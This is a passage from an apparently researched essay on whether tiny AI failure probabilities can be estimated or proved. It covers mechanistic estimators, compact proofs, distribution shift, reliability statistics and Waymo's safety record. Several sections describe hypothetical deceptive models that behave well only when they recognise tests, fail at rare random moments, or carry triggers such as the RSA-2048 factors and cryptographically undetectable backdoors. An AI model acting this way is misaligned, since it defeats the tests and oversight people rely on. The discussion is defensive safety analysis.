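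The method's advantage over sampling grew as events became rarer, but its error grew too. It remained the best method until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N, or about one in 57 million. For still rarer events, no method was clearly better than guessing a probability of zero. A one-in-a-billion failure would be about 18 times rarer than that limit. Tracking more cumulants might extend the range, but Wu and colleagues tested only the third-order version on rare events.

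They also tried estimating the mean and variance of the last input by sampling, then assuming a normal distribution. This did worse, mainly because it ignored the higher cumulants. Adding a sampled third cumulant helped, but cumulant propagation calculated it more accurately. So on these networks, analysing the weights gave better information about the tail than running the network.

The advantage depends on the weights being random. Higher-order patterns that would be negligible in a random network can become important through training, and a hidden trigger could be one of them. The Alignment Research Center thinks an estimator for trained networks would need "advice" about which patterns to track, updated at each training step. It compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. Real requests are also a problem,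 because nobody can write their distribution as a formula.

The eventual aim is to train models on mechanistic estimates, so that training could reduce the probability of a catastrophe that never appears in a batch of examples. In a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. Ordinary training was slightly more efficient than training on mechanistic estimates, possibly because its random errors partly cancel over many steps, while the errors of the mechanistic estimate may stay in the same direction.

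### The white-box estimation contest

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center invited others to improve on these algorithms in a contest hosted by AIcrowd, with prizes of at least $100,000. Entrants can use any method to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a computing budget. The centre strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

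Phase 1 used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, a depth that favours sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their method grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. For K = 3, going from 4 to 32 layers would multiply the squared error by 512, while sampling error does not grow with depth.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, posted on 13 August 2026, is a contestant's survey of the published write-ups. It found that sampling methods were well ahead. In one entrant's measurements, a method based only on means and variances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Another entrant found that the gain from tracking third cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32 layers. Fourth cumulants did not help, because the program ran out of memory even with 122 gigabytes.

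jamesrahenry (2026), in an update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, describes a new mechanistic estimator that reduced the error by 77% compared with the centre's third-order method. But its error was still 7.94 times that of quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on evenly spread inputs instead of random ones. Another entrant tested how far such methods could go by supplying the exact means and covariances at every layer. Even that would have earned only about fifth place on the public leaderboard.

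Sampling and estimates from internal structure may work best together. One of the leading documented entries ran the network on 66,048 evenly spread directions, then corrected the result by calculating how activations are distributed in the first nine layers. The correction reduced squared error by 17.6% on average and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

These results are provisional. As of 18 August, the organisers had not announced the scores on networks held back for the final evaluation, and many strong entrants had published nothing. The organisers had also removed two top-ranked entries whose accuracy no published method could explain.

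Phase 2 uses wider and shallower networks, with width 1,024 and depth 16. Their depth-to-width ratio is 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which cumulant propagation did well. An early entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averages the estimates from covariance propagation (75% weight) and sampling (25% weight), and reports a 24.85% improvement over its baseline.

The contest is a good test of how well these methods handle depth, but it scores their estimates of average outputs. A method that does worse than sampling on averages could still do better on rare events, where sampling is much less accurate.

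### Proofs that use a network's structure

Compact proofs use a network's structure to prove a bound rather than produce an estimate. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes such a bound easier to prove. They trained small transformers with 151 random seeds to output the largest of a few numbers, and developed 102 computer-assisted ways to prove a lower bound on accuracy.

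The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input, which for four numbers from 0 to 63 means about 16.8 million runs. A shorter proof can use the fact that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. If the proof shows that this mechanism works by a wide enough margin, it does not have to check each combination of the smaller numbers. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account of it gave a tighter bound.

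The main obstacle was the part of the weights with no recognisable structure. A proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of each leftover piece and add these effects together. For example, 100 errors of size 1 could add up to 100, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about 10 in size. The Alignment Research Center's estimators would use the smaller figure, which is usually more accurate but not guaranteed.

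These proofs also bound an average, because accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model gets right. A proof of 95% accuracy on the 16.8 million inputs would allow about 840,000 mistakes and would not limit how harmful they are. To rule out a rare failure, the proof would have to establish 100% accuracy, or at least correct behaviour on every input where a mistake would be dangerous.

Later work has applied compact proofs to other small networks. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross (2024) studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, and therefore 14,400 pairs. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for roughly half of the networks. Explanations from earlier research were too incomplete to prove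 any useful bound, even though the task is small enough for a computer to check every input.

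## Whether a bound survives a change of inputs or a deliberate trigger

In the experiments on low probability estimation, the researchers chose the input distributions, such as random Python tokens or normally distributed numbers. In deployment, users, tools and attackers determine the inputs, and a tail probability that is correct for one distribution can be far too low for another.

### How far a bound can stretch

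Let D be the distribution of inputs in testing, D′ the distribution in use, and F the set of inputs on which the model fails. Suppose no input is more than M times as likely in use as in testing, so that D′(x) ≤ M × D(x) for every x. Adding up both sides over the inputs in F gives

P(F in use) ≤ M × P(F in testing)

Mathematicians call this step a change of measure. With M at one million, a failure probability of one in a billion in testing guarantees only that the probability in use is at most one in a thousand. The guarantee cannot be better, because the failing inputs may be the ones that become a million times more likely. To guarantee at most one in a billion in use, the tests would have to establish a failure probability of at most 10⁻¹⁵. By the rule of three, that requires 3 × 10¹⁵ requests without a failure.

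If an input occurs in real use but never in testing, no M is large enough, so M gives no bound. If such new inputs make up a share η of real use and M applies to all the others, the failure probability in use is at most M × P(F in testing) + η. For example, if one real request in 10,000 is new, no amount of testing can bring this bound below one in 10,000.

When inputs are long, M can be large even if each token's probability changes only slightly. If each token, given the tokens before it, can be up to 1% more likely in use than in testing, a text of 1,000 tokens can be 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. At 5% per token, the factor is about 10²¹.

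Another version of the bound tolerates a few inputs with very high ratios. Let w(x) = D′(x)/D(x). If D covers every input that occurs in use, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

P(F in use) ≤ √(E[w²] × P(F in testing))

where the expected value is over test inputs. If E[w²] is 100, one in a billion in testing becomes about one in 3,000 in use. The square root makes this a poor bargain for very rare failures.

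Nobody can measure M by sampling, because it depends on inputs too rare to appear in a sample. But if some behaviour is k times as common in use as in testing, M must be at least k. When Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, so M was at least about 21 if the tools' responses count as inputs.

Testers can widen the test distribution, for example by adding noise to the training inputs, as the Alignment Research Center suggests. At the extreme, a uniform distribution over all possible inputs would include any catastrophic ones. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, so M could be almost that large. The centre concedes that the catastrophic inputs in such a distribution might be highly unrealistic. It also proposes treating a red team's whole procedure as a distribution and estimating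 the chance that the procedure would find a catastrophic input, even if it has never found one.

### Correlations that exist only in the world

David Matolcsi, a former Alignment Research Center researcher, doubts that analysing a network can predict how often ordinary failures will happen in use. Suppose an analysis shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property appears in two. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion.

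But people who write extremely unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If a tenth of the prompts with one property had all three, the true probability would be 2 in 100,000, which is 2.5 million times the estimate. A sample of 10,000 prompts would still have an 82% chance of containing none with all three. The correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so analyzing the weights can't reveal it unless the model has learned it.

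The Alignment Research Center argues that an estimator only has to represent the input distribution as well as the model does. If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, analyzing the weights should reveal this. And if a deceptive model has learned that a good opportunity to cause harm is coming, the estimate should reflect that.

Matolcsi calls this a reasonable position, but thinks it means giving up on predicting ordinary misbehaviour. A model that turns hostile on certain prompts probably contains no information about how often people will send them. An estimator that only matched the model would therefore be of little use to a developer who wanted the real failure rate.

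He also finds the standard unclear. "What the model knows" could mean probabilities that training has built into the weights, an idea he says he still cannot explain after his time at the centre. It could also mean the probability that a scheming model assigns to its chosen signal while it plans. In the second case, the information is in a single episode of planning, and he does not see how passing a whole distribution through the network would extract it. The task would then be the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or finding out what a model believes when it may not report its beliefs honestly.

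The Alignment Research Center has spent very little time on its plan to fit a distribution to real inputs before analysing the model, but by June 2026 it saw the remaining work as a series of bounded technical questions. In Matolcsi's example, the plan would work only if the fitted distribution could represent the link between the three properties and if the real inputs contained enough evidence of that link, which would take more than two instances of each property.

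Matolcsi's biggest worry is that the estimates may be impossible even when the input distribution is known exactly. Suppose ChatGPT receives ten words drawn at random from a dictionary, and we want the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many ways that he sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the web, the answer depends on what it finds there. Importance sampling might give a usable estimate for the version without web access, but it would have to generate such replies, and the centre wants a method that doesn't need to.

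He is more hopeful about using the estimates only as a training signal. An adversary would propose distributions of inputs, and developers would train the model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe on each. They would not have to believe the estimates. But it is hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample looks realistic, and training against an unreliable estimate could lower it without making the model safer.

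### Tests that a model recognises

Some models may behave well only when they recognise a test. Let r be the share of test inputs that such a model recognises, s the share of real inputs that it mistakes for tests, and f its failure rate on everything else. It fails at a rate of (1 − r)f in testing and (1 − s)f in use, so the rate in use is higher by a factor of

(1 − s)/(1 − r)

The detector in Williams and colleagues' experiments recognised 98.9% of tests (r) and mistook 5.4% of real use for tests (s). A model that distinguished tests from use this well could fail about 86 times as often in use as in testing. After a million tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure probability in use would be about 1 in 3,900 instead of 3 in a million. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would bound its failure probability in use.

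Replaying real conversations brings the factor close to 1, but a more capable model might pick up cues that the detector missed. Replays can also only repeat situations that have already come up.

A deceptive model could also escape detection without recognising any tests. The Alignment Research Center points out that it could act catastrophically at random, so rarely that it would probably get through training but often enough to matter over a much longer deployment. If the probability were one in 100 million, the model would have a 90% chance of completing ten million training episodes without a catastrophe, and would almost certainly cause one in a billion uses. Here M is 1, and the only obstacle is the sample size.

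### A trigger that nobody can produce

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has made public. Paul Christiano imagined a model that behaves well until its input contains these primes, and then behaves badly. The model can check a proposed pair with one multiplication. An adversary who understood this mechanism perfectly still could not write an input that triggered the bad behavior, but the model might receive the primes years later, after someone had found them.

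Testers could include random primes in their inputs. If the factors have 1,024 bits each, there are about 10³⁰⁵ candidates, so the chance of picking a factor is about 10⁻³⁰⁵. Cleverer methods can do far better, but the difficulty of factoring limits them. If a program produced a factor with probability p per run, someone could factor RSA-2048 by running it about 1/p times and checking each result. Therefore p cannot be much larger than the number of operations in one run divided by the number needed to factor RSA-2048, which is about 2¹¹² by a standard estimate. If each run takes a billion operations, p is at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁵.

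A perfect estimator would output this tiny probability, which would be correct for the test distribution, but the model would still misbehave once the factors became known. Matolcsi adds that training the model to lower the estimate would probably not change the plan, because the signal would be too small to distinguish from noise.

The Alignment Research Center accepts that its current methods would miss such a model. It also mentions a model that waits for a future event it has predicted from "arcane sociological principles". The centre hopes to catch both by including in its estimate everything the model has learned about its future inputs. Matolcsi thinks there is no concrete proposal for how to do this.

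Relaxed adversarial training would let the adversary describe a trigger without producing it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives Christiano's two conditions. It must be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on every permitted description, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists. These conditions would allow "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" but not "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass on the second. Some triggers that can be described may not exist. For example, nobody has proved that any input has an all-zero SHA-512 hash, so a model that would cause harm only on such an input might never do so.

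In early December 2026 there was no public sign that anyone had factored RSA-2048. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents had made attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper, but that 2,048-bit keys remained secure. Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim to have cracked RSA-2048, but *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) found no public evidence for it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) still accepts RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, and SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) infers from this that AI has made no progress on factoring. That inference is slightly too strong, given the cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys.

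Some doubt remains, because the public does not know everything the AI companies have found. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. A laboratory that secretly solved such a puzzle could test its models on the answer before anyone else had it, but it would have to guess which puzzle a model's trigger depended on.

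### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A person can also plant a trigger, known as a backdoor, on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it alter a few minor details of any application so that the model approves it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove two theorems:

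- Anyone can add such a backdoor to any model so that, without the key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the original and the altered model differ.
- For two simple kinds of model built on random features, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor even with the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm correctly and tampers only with its random numbers.

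If no efficient algorithm can find an input on which a model and its backdoored copy differ, their tail probabilities are practically the same under every distribution that a tester could sample from. Yet someone with the backdoor's key can make the copy fail on a slightly changed version of any input. Further training by gradient descent does not necessarily remove the backdoor. Adding random noise to each input can disable it, but only if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes are.

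Tampering with the random numbers also creates a problem for the Alignment Research Center's plan to watch training. The altered numbers look random even to someone who sees them, so an observer could follow every step without noticing the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers or require proof that the company drew them fairly. A developer that trains its own models can do this easily.

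The result also limits what certificates can do. Suppose a training algorithm always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. A sound procedure would never certify a backdoored model as robust, because it isn't. If an efficient procedure did certify the honest models, its output could be used to detect the backdoor, so it must fail to certify almost all of the honest models too. A valid certificate remains valid, but many safe models may be impossible to certify in practice.

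The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) later studied a game less favourable to the attacker, whose method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Defence is exactly as hard as learning if computation is unlimited. With limited computation it is strictly easier than learning, but impossible for classes of functions rich enough to allow obfuscation, which thoroughly scrambles a program's code. A large enough neural network can run a scrambled program, so no efficient defence can work for all networks.

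But ordinary training may not be able to produce such a network. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and get an equally accurate recogniser. If the rule for recognising the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret behind the trigger was a single position in the text. When recovering the secret was a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

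This is reassuring about poisoned data, but the defender needs examples of the trigger, and someone looking for an unknown rare failure has none. Recovering the rule may also not be enough, since in Christiano's example everyone can know the rule and still be unable to produce the factors.

### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

The theorem about arbitrary models needs only one secure digital signature scheme. Some common schemes use elliptic curves, and according to SMBlog, the NSA's advice implies that many current curves are less secure than experts had thought. An attacker could still choose a different scheme. NIST, the US standards agency, has post-quantum standards that include signature schemes. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found do not affect these standards, and NIST (2026) remains confident in them.

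Some backdoors stay hidden even from someone who reads the weights, and one of these relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks lattices with extra algebraic structure, including the type used in some of the NIST standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives a panel of cryptographers' judgment that attacking even the smallest of these standards with this algorithm would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks need.

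The backdoor relies on unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on these, and CIRG considers the theory behind them stronger than before. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of lattice cryptography. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has also led to slightly faster classical attacks on structured lattices, but an attack would have to run in polynomial time to undermine the theorem.

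The other such backdoor, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, relies on the planted clique hypothesis, which the refutation does not contradict. The status of obfuscation is less clear, because leading constructions rely partly on special elliptic curves, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether the unpublished weaknesses extend to those curves.

An efficient algorithm for the underlying lattice problem could help defenders expose the planted backdoor that relies on that problem being hard. With Christiano's model, the same kind of progress could trigger the failure.

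### How the four approaches cope

Theories of typical behaviour offer the least protection against a planted trigger. In Goldwasser and colleagues' simple models, any statistic that a theorist could efficiently calculate from the weights has practically the same distribution with and without the backdoor. Theories of typical behaviour might still predict how a moderate shift in the inputs will affect average loss.

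Forecasts from measured behaviour can correct for a shift if the forecaster knows the ratio w(x) for each test input and weights each result by it. This weighting divides the effective sample size by about E[w²], so if E[w²] is 100, a million tests count as about 10,000. The correction cannot help if the model recognises the tests or the trigger never appears in them, because the test scores then contain no sign of the failure.

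With an estimator based on the weights, developers could enter a new input distribution and recalculate without running new tests. The estimator might also expose a model that behaves well only in tests, because the mechanism that recognises tests is in the weights. But someone would still have to specify the distribution, and any distribution they could write down would give almost zero probability to a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048.

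A certificate does not depend on the input distribution, so a change in how often inputs occur cannot weaken it, but it covers only the inputs in its stated set. If that set contains every text of up to 1,000 characters, it includes the factors of RSA-2048. A sound verifier then could not certify Christiano's model, which fails when given those factors, even though nobody knows what they are. It probably also could not certify a model triggered by an input whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros, even if no such input exists, because it would have to prove that none does.

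Checking each answer or action at run time removes the need to find the trigger. In Amit and colleagues' scheme, the verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer to any question, so a triggered model could do little more than withhold a correct one. The gatekeeper in guaranteed safe AI would likewise check a triggered model's actions before they took effect. But its proofs depend on a world model, which the trigger event could make false. For example, a world model that treats digitally signed commands as genuine could become wrong when someone learns to factor the keys that protect them.

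## How small a failure probability can be justified, and how small it must be

Suppose an AI system answers a billion queries a day, and its operator will accept at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe in a year. The system answers n = 3.65 × 10¹¹ queries in that time. If failures are independent, the tail probability p has to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

which gives p ≤ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 3 in 10¹⁴. A failure rate of one in a billion would mean about one catastrophe a day.

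The best-known requirement comes from civil aviation, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write that a critical system that just meets this requirement has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That is about a third of a percent per year, so the operator's 1% is the looser standard. The per-query figure looks much stricter only because the AI system handles about 42 million queries an hour.

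### What testing can show

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3 in 10¹⁴ would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ queries without a failure, or 300 years of traffic.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did the same calculation for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second processes 360,000 of them in a ten-hour flight. To have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight, it can fail on only a fraction of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs. A program that just met this limit would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Even if 10,000 copies ran in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

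Fixing faults as they are found does not help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its first few bugs. If the trend had continued, they would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and the last of these would have taken about 340,000 years to show up. The most frequent faults appear first, so each remaining one is harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

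They also calculate what a clean record should lead an observer to expect. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

One year without failure therefore gives an even chance of a second, and it would take 99 such years to give a 99% chance of another. An observer who starts out confident can reach a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of that initial confidence. The developer's past successes add little. If all ten earlier products met the requirement, a similar calculation gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of missing it, even if it is no more novel than the others.

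Computers have since become fast enough to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the program that checks the answers is reliable. AI developers face the same problem, because even 10¹⁴ queries with no detected catastrophe would prove little if the detector missed the failures. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

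The limit depends on the system. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 16 months. An AI operator could similarly reduce the testing needed by restricting what the model can do. If only one query in a million gives the model the power to cause a catastrophe, its failure rate on those queries can be as high as 3 in 100 million. About 110 million tests without a failure would then be enough, which a large developer could afford. This works only if the tests resemble the dangerous queries and the other queries are as harmless as the operator believes.

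### The chance that the argument is wrong

A claim that goes beyond what tests can show has to rest on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

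Suppose an argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹, but has a 10⁻³ chance of being flawed, and the probability of a catastrophe if it is flawed is 10⁻³. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻⁶. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Lowering the calculated figure to 10⁻¹² would barely change this total. Lowering the total substantially would require a more trustworthy argument or a reason to think that little harm would follow if the argument failed.

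*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some critics feared could destroy the Earth. It suggests that the chance of an error in the official safety assessment is something like one in 10 or one in 100, and concludes that this chance accounts for most of the upper bound on the risk. The actual risk could be lower, because the collider could be perfectly safe even if the assessment were wrong.

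For a system that people use many times, the combined figure can also overstate the risk if the queries are treated as independent. At one in a million per query, a million independent queries would have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. In fact, the argument is either sound for all the queries or flawed for all of them. If it is sound, the chance of a catastrophe in a million queries is 0.1%. There is also a 0.1% chance that it is flawed, in which case a catastrophe is almost certain. The total risk is therefore about 0.2%.

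The yearly risk of a catastrophe is at most the chance that the argument is flawed plus the chance of a catastrophe if it is sound. An operator who accepts a yearly risk of 1% could allow 0.5% for each. The operator would then need an argument that the failure rate is below 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per query, but that argument would need only a 99.5% chance of being sound.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that they would now put much more emphasis on the confidence behind each claim. They also recommended estimating the probability that a program is perfect. A program with a 99% chance of containing no dangerous fault has at most a 1% chance of ever failing dangerously, however many queries it answers. No test of practical length could support such a claim for a program that answers a billion queries a day, but a proof or a thorough understanding of the program might.

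### How theories, estimates and proofs compare

A theory of typical behaviour is currently unlikely to justify 99.5% confidence, because its approximations can fail in the tail, as the infinite-width limit did. Forecasts from measured behaviour have a known but high error rate. In Jones and colleagues' work, 34% of forecasts of the greatest misuse risk were too low.

Researchers could come to trust a mechanistic estimator through its track record. By the rule of three, 600 checks without a serious error would support a success rate of at least 99.5% with 95% confidence. But researchers can check an estimate only if the failure is common enough to count. On random networks, cumulant propagation stopped beating a guess of zero when the probability fell to about one in 57 million. Trusting an estimator at 10⁻¹⁴ because it worked at 10⁻⁶ would mean assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones,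 an assumption the Alignment Research Center rules out for its estimators.

A machine-checked proof comes closest to the required confidence. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini worried that people and programs make mistakes in proofs, and that proofs describe a formal model rather than the real product. Dickson also raises the second objection. Proof checkers such as Lean have largely removed the first problem, but the second remains and is hard to quantify. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting evidence on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

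The confidence a proof deserves therefore depends on its subject. It may well reach 99.5% for a firewall, but it is unlikely to do so for a claim that a chatbot's advice will harm nobody, because that claim depends on a model of human behaviour. Random checks of a model's answers have a similar limit. Sixty checks of a multiplication reduce the chance of accepting a wrong result to about 10⁻¹⁸, but a hardware fault or a bad source of random numbers is then a far bigger risk.

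### Driverless cars, where averages serve

For some AI systems, average performance is a reasonable basis for deciding whether they are safe enough. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets, a reduction of 82%. Over that distance, its cars had about 183 such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020. Random variation would change a count of 183 by only about 15% either way, so it cannot explain the difference.

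An independent analysis supports the company's claim. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and excludes incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

The evidence becomes weaker as the events become rarer. Waymo's 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. If some kind of accident has not happened in 271 million miles, we can conclude only that it probably happens less than once in 90 million miles. The software has also changed over those miles. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT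 says these constant changes make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from miles driven with older versions. He also thinks driverless taxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

The human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo had problems in November 2026. On 5 November, three of its driverless cars entered the same construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in every city.

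Similar incidents had occurred in May. Claims Journal's *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because a software fault could make them enter a closed construction zone and keep driving. Sataua reports that the cars continued to enter such zones after the company had made changes.

If each car had a one in a thousand chance of misreading a closure, and the cars erred independently, the chance that three would all misread it would be one in a billion. For cars running the same software in the same closure, the chance could be close to one in a thousand. Three cars misreading one closure therefore suggest a shared flaw rather than three separate mistakes. Nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so the incidents do not affect the injury rate.

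Averages can still guide decisions about driverless taxis because most crashes are separate events that each harm a few people, and there are enough of them to count. Regulators can also act on a warning, as California did. Neither condition holds for a catastrophe that would happen once and could not be undone. The comparison with human drivers would also fail if a flaw made thousands of cars crash on the same day, because human drivers do not all make the same mistake at once.

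### Whether worst-case standards are needed

Worst-case standards make the most sense when someone or something is searching for a failure. If a hostile model proposes a plan and ten people check it for traps, the model will choose a plan whose trap they are likely to miss, even if most possible plans are harmless. Attackers who look for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards create the same problem.

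A pessimistic assumption can also be convenient. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they know this is usually false, because a method that works under that assumption works under milder ones. Worst-case thinking can also cover dangers too numerous to assess one by one. A saboteur among the people who label a model's training data may be unlikely, but if there are a hundred independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of being real, there is a 63% chance that at least one is.

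The main objection is that the standard may be impossible to meet, or possible only for a useless system, such as a model that never gives harmful advice because it refuses every request. Redwood Research's story filter discarded about a quarter of the harmless sentences and still let some injuries through.

Some arguments for pessimism also don't involve an adversary. For example, some researchers think training is likely to produce a deceptive model because there are more ways for a model to be deceptive than to be honest. Probabilities are the right tool for this question, and a worst-case assumption would give the wrong answer, because training doesn't search for the worst possible model. If half of the models it might produce were safe, there would be about an even chance of getting a safe one.

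Another objection is that taking tiny probabilities seriously would mean forbidding almost everything, since someone can always imagine a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that a bigger potential disaster justifies caution at a lower probability, replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It accepts that they are rough and disputed, but so were estimates of the risk of launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, for which there were no large statistical trials either. The same reply works for the requirement of 3 in 10¹⁴, which is tiny only because it applies to a single query. Over a year's queries, it adds up to a 1% risk.

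A narrower standard would require worst-case assurance only against malign failures, in which a competent system pursues an unintended goal. This would suit estimates of the probability of perfection, because whether a model has a hidden goal depends mainly on the model, not on the query. Being 99.5% confident that it has none would therefore apply to a whole year of queries at once. Developers could then handle benign failures as engineers handle other faults, with tests, measured failure rates and limits on what the system controls.

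This is probably the most realistic worst-case standard, but it leaves two gaps. A prompt or later fine-tuning could give a model a harmful goal that it did not have when developers examined it. A benign mistake can also be catastrophic if the system runs a power grid or designs viruses, so those uses need a very low limit on benign failures too.

### Layered defences

If no single safeguard is reliable enough, developers can combine several. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the system fails 10% of the time, as it would with only one safeguard. Even if only one event in a thousand disables all ten, the combined failure rate is at least one in a thousand, ten million times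 the rate for independent safeguards.

Software engineers tried something similar by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together in about 3 of every 10¹² runs. At one run per second, the system's probability of failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, that hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

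Experiments showed that several versions were more reliable than one, but much less so than if they had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being difficult for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program fails once in 1,000 inputs, so if the failures were independent, both would fail on the same input once in a million. But both fail once in 10,000, even if their mistakes on the difficult inputs are unrelated. An attacker who chose only difficult inputs would make both fail once in 100.

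Dung and Mai ask how far the same problem affects AI safety techniques. They consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

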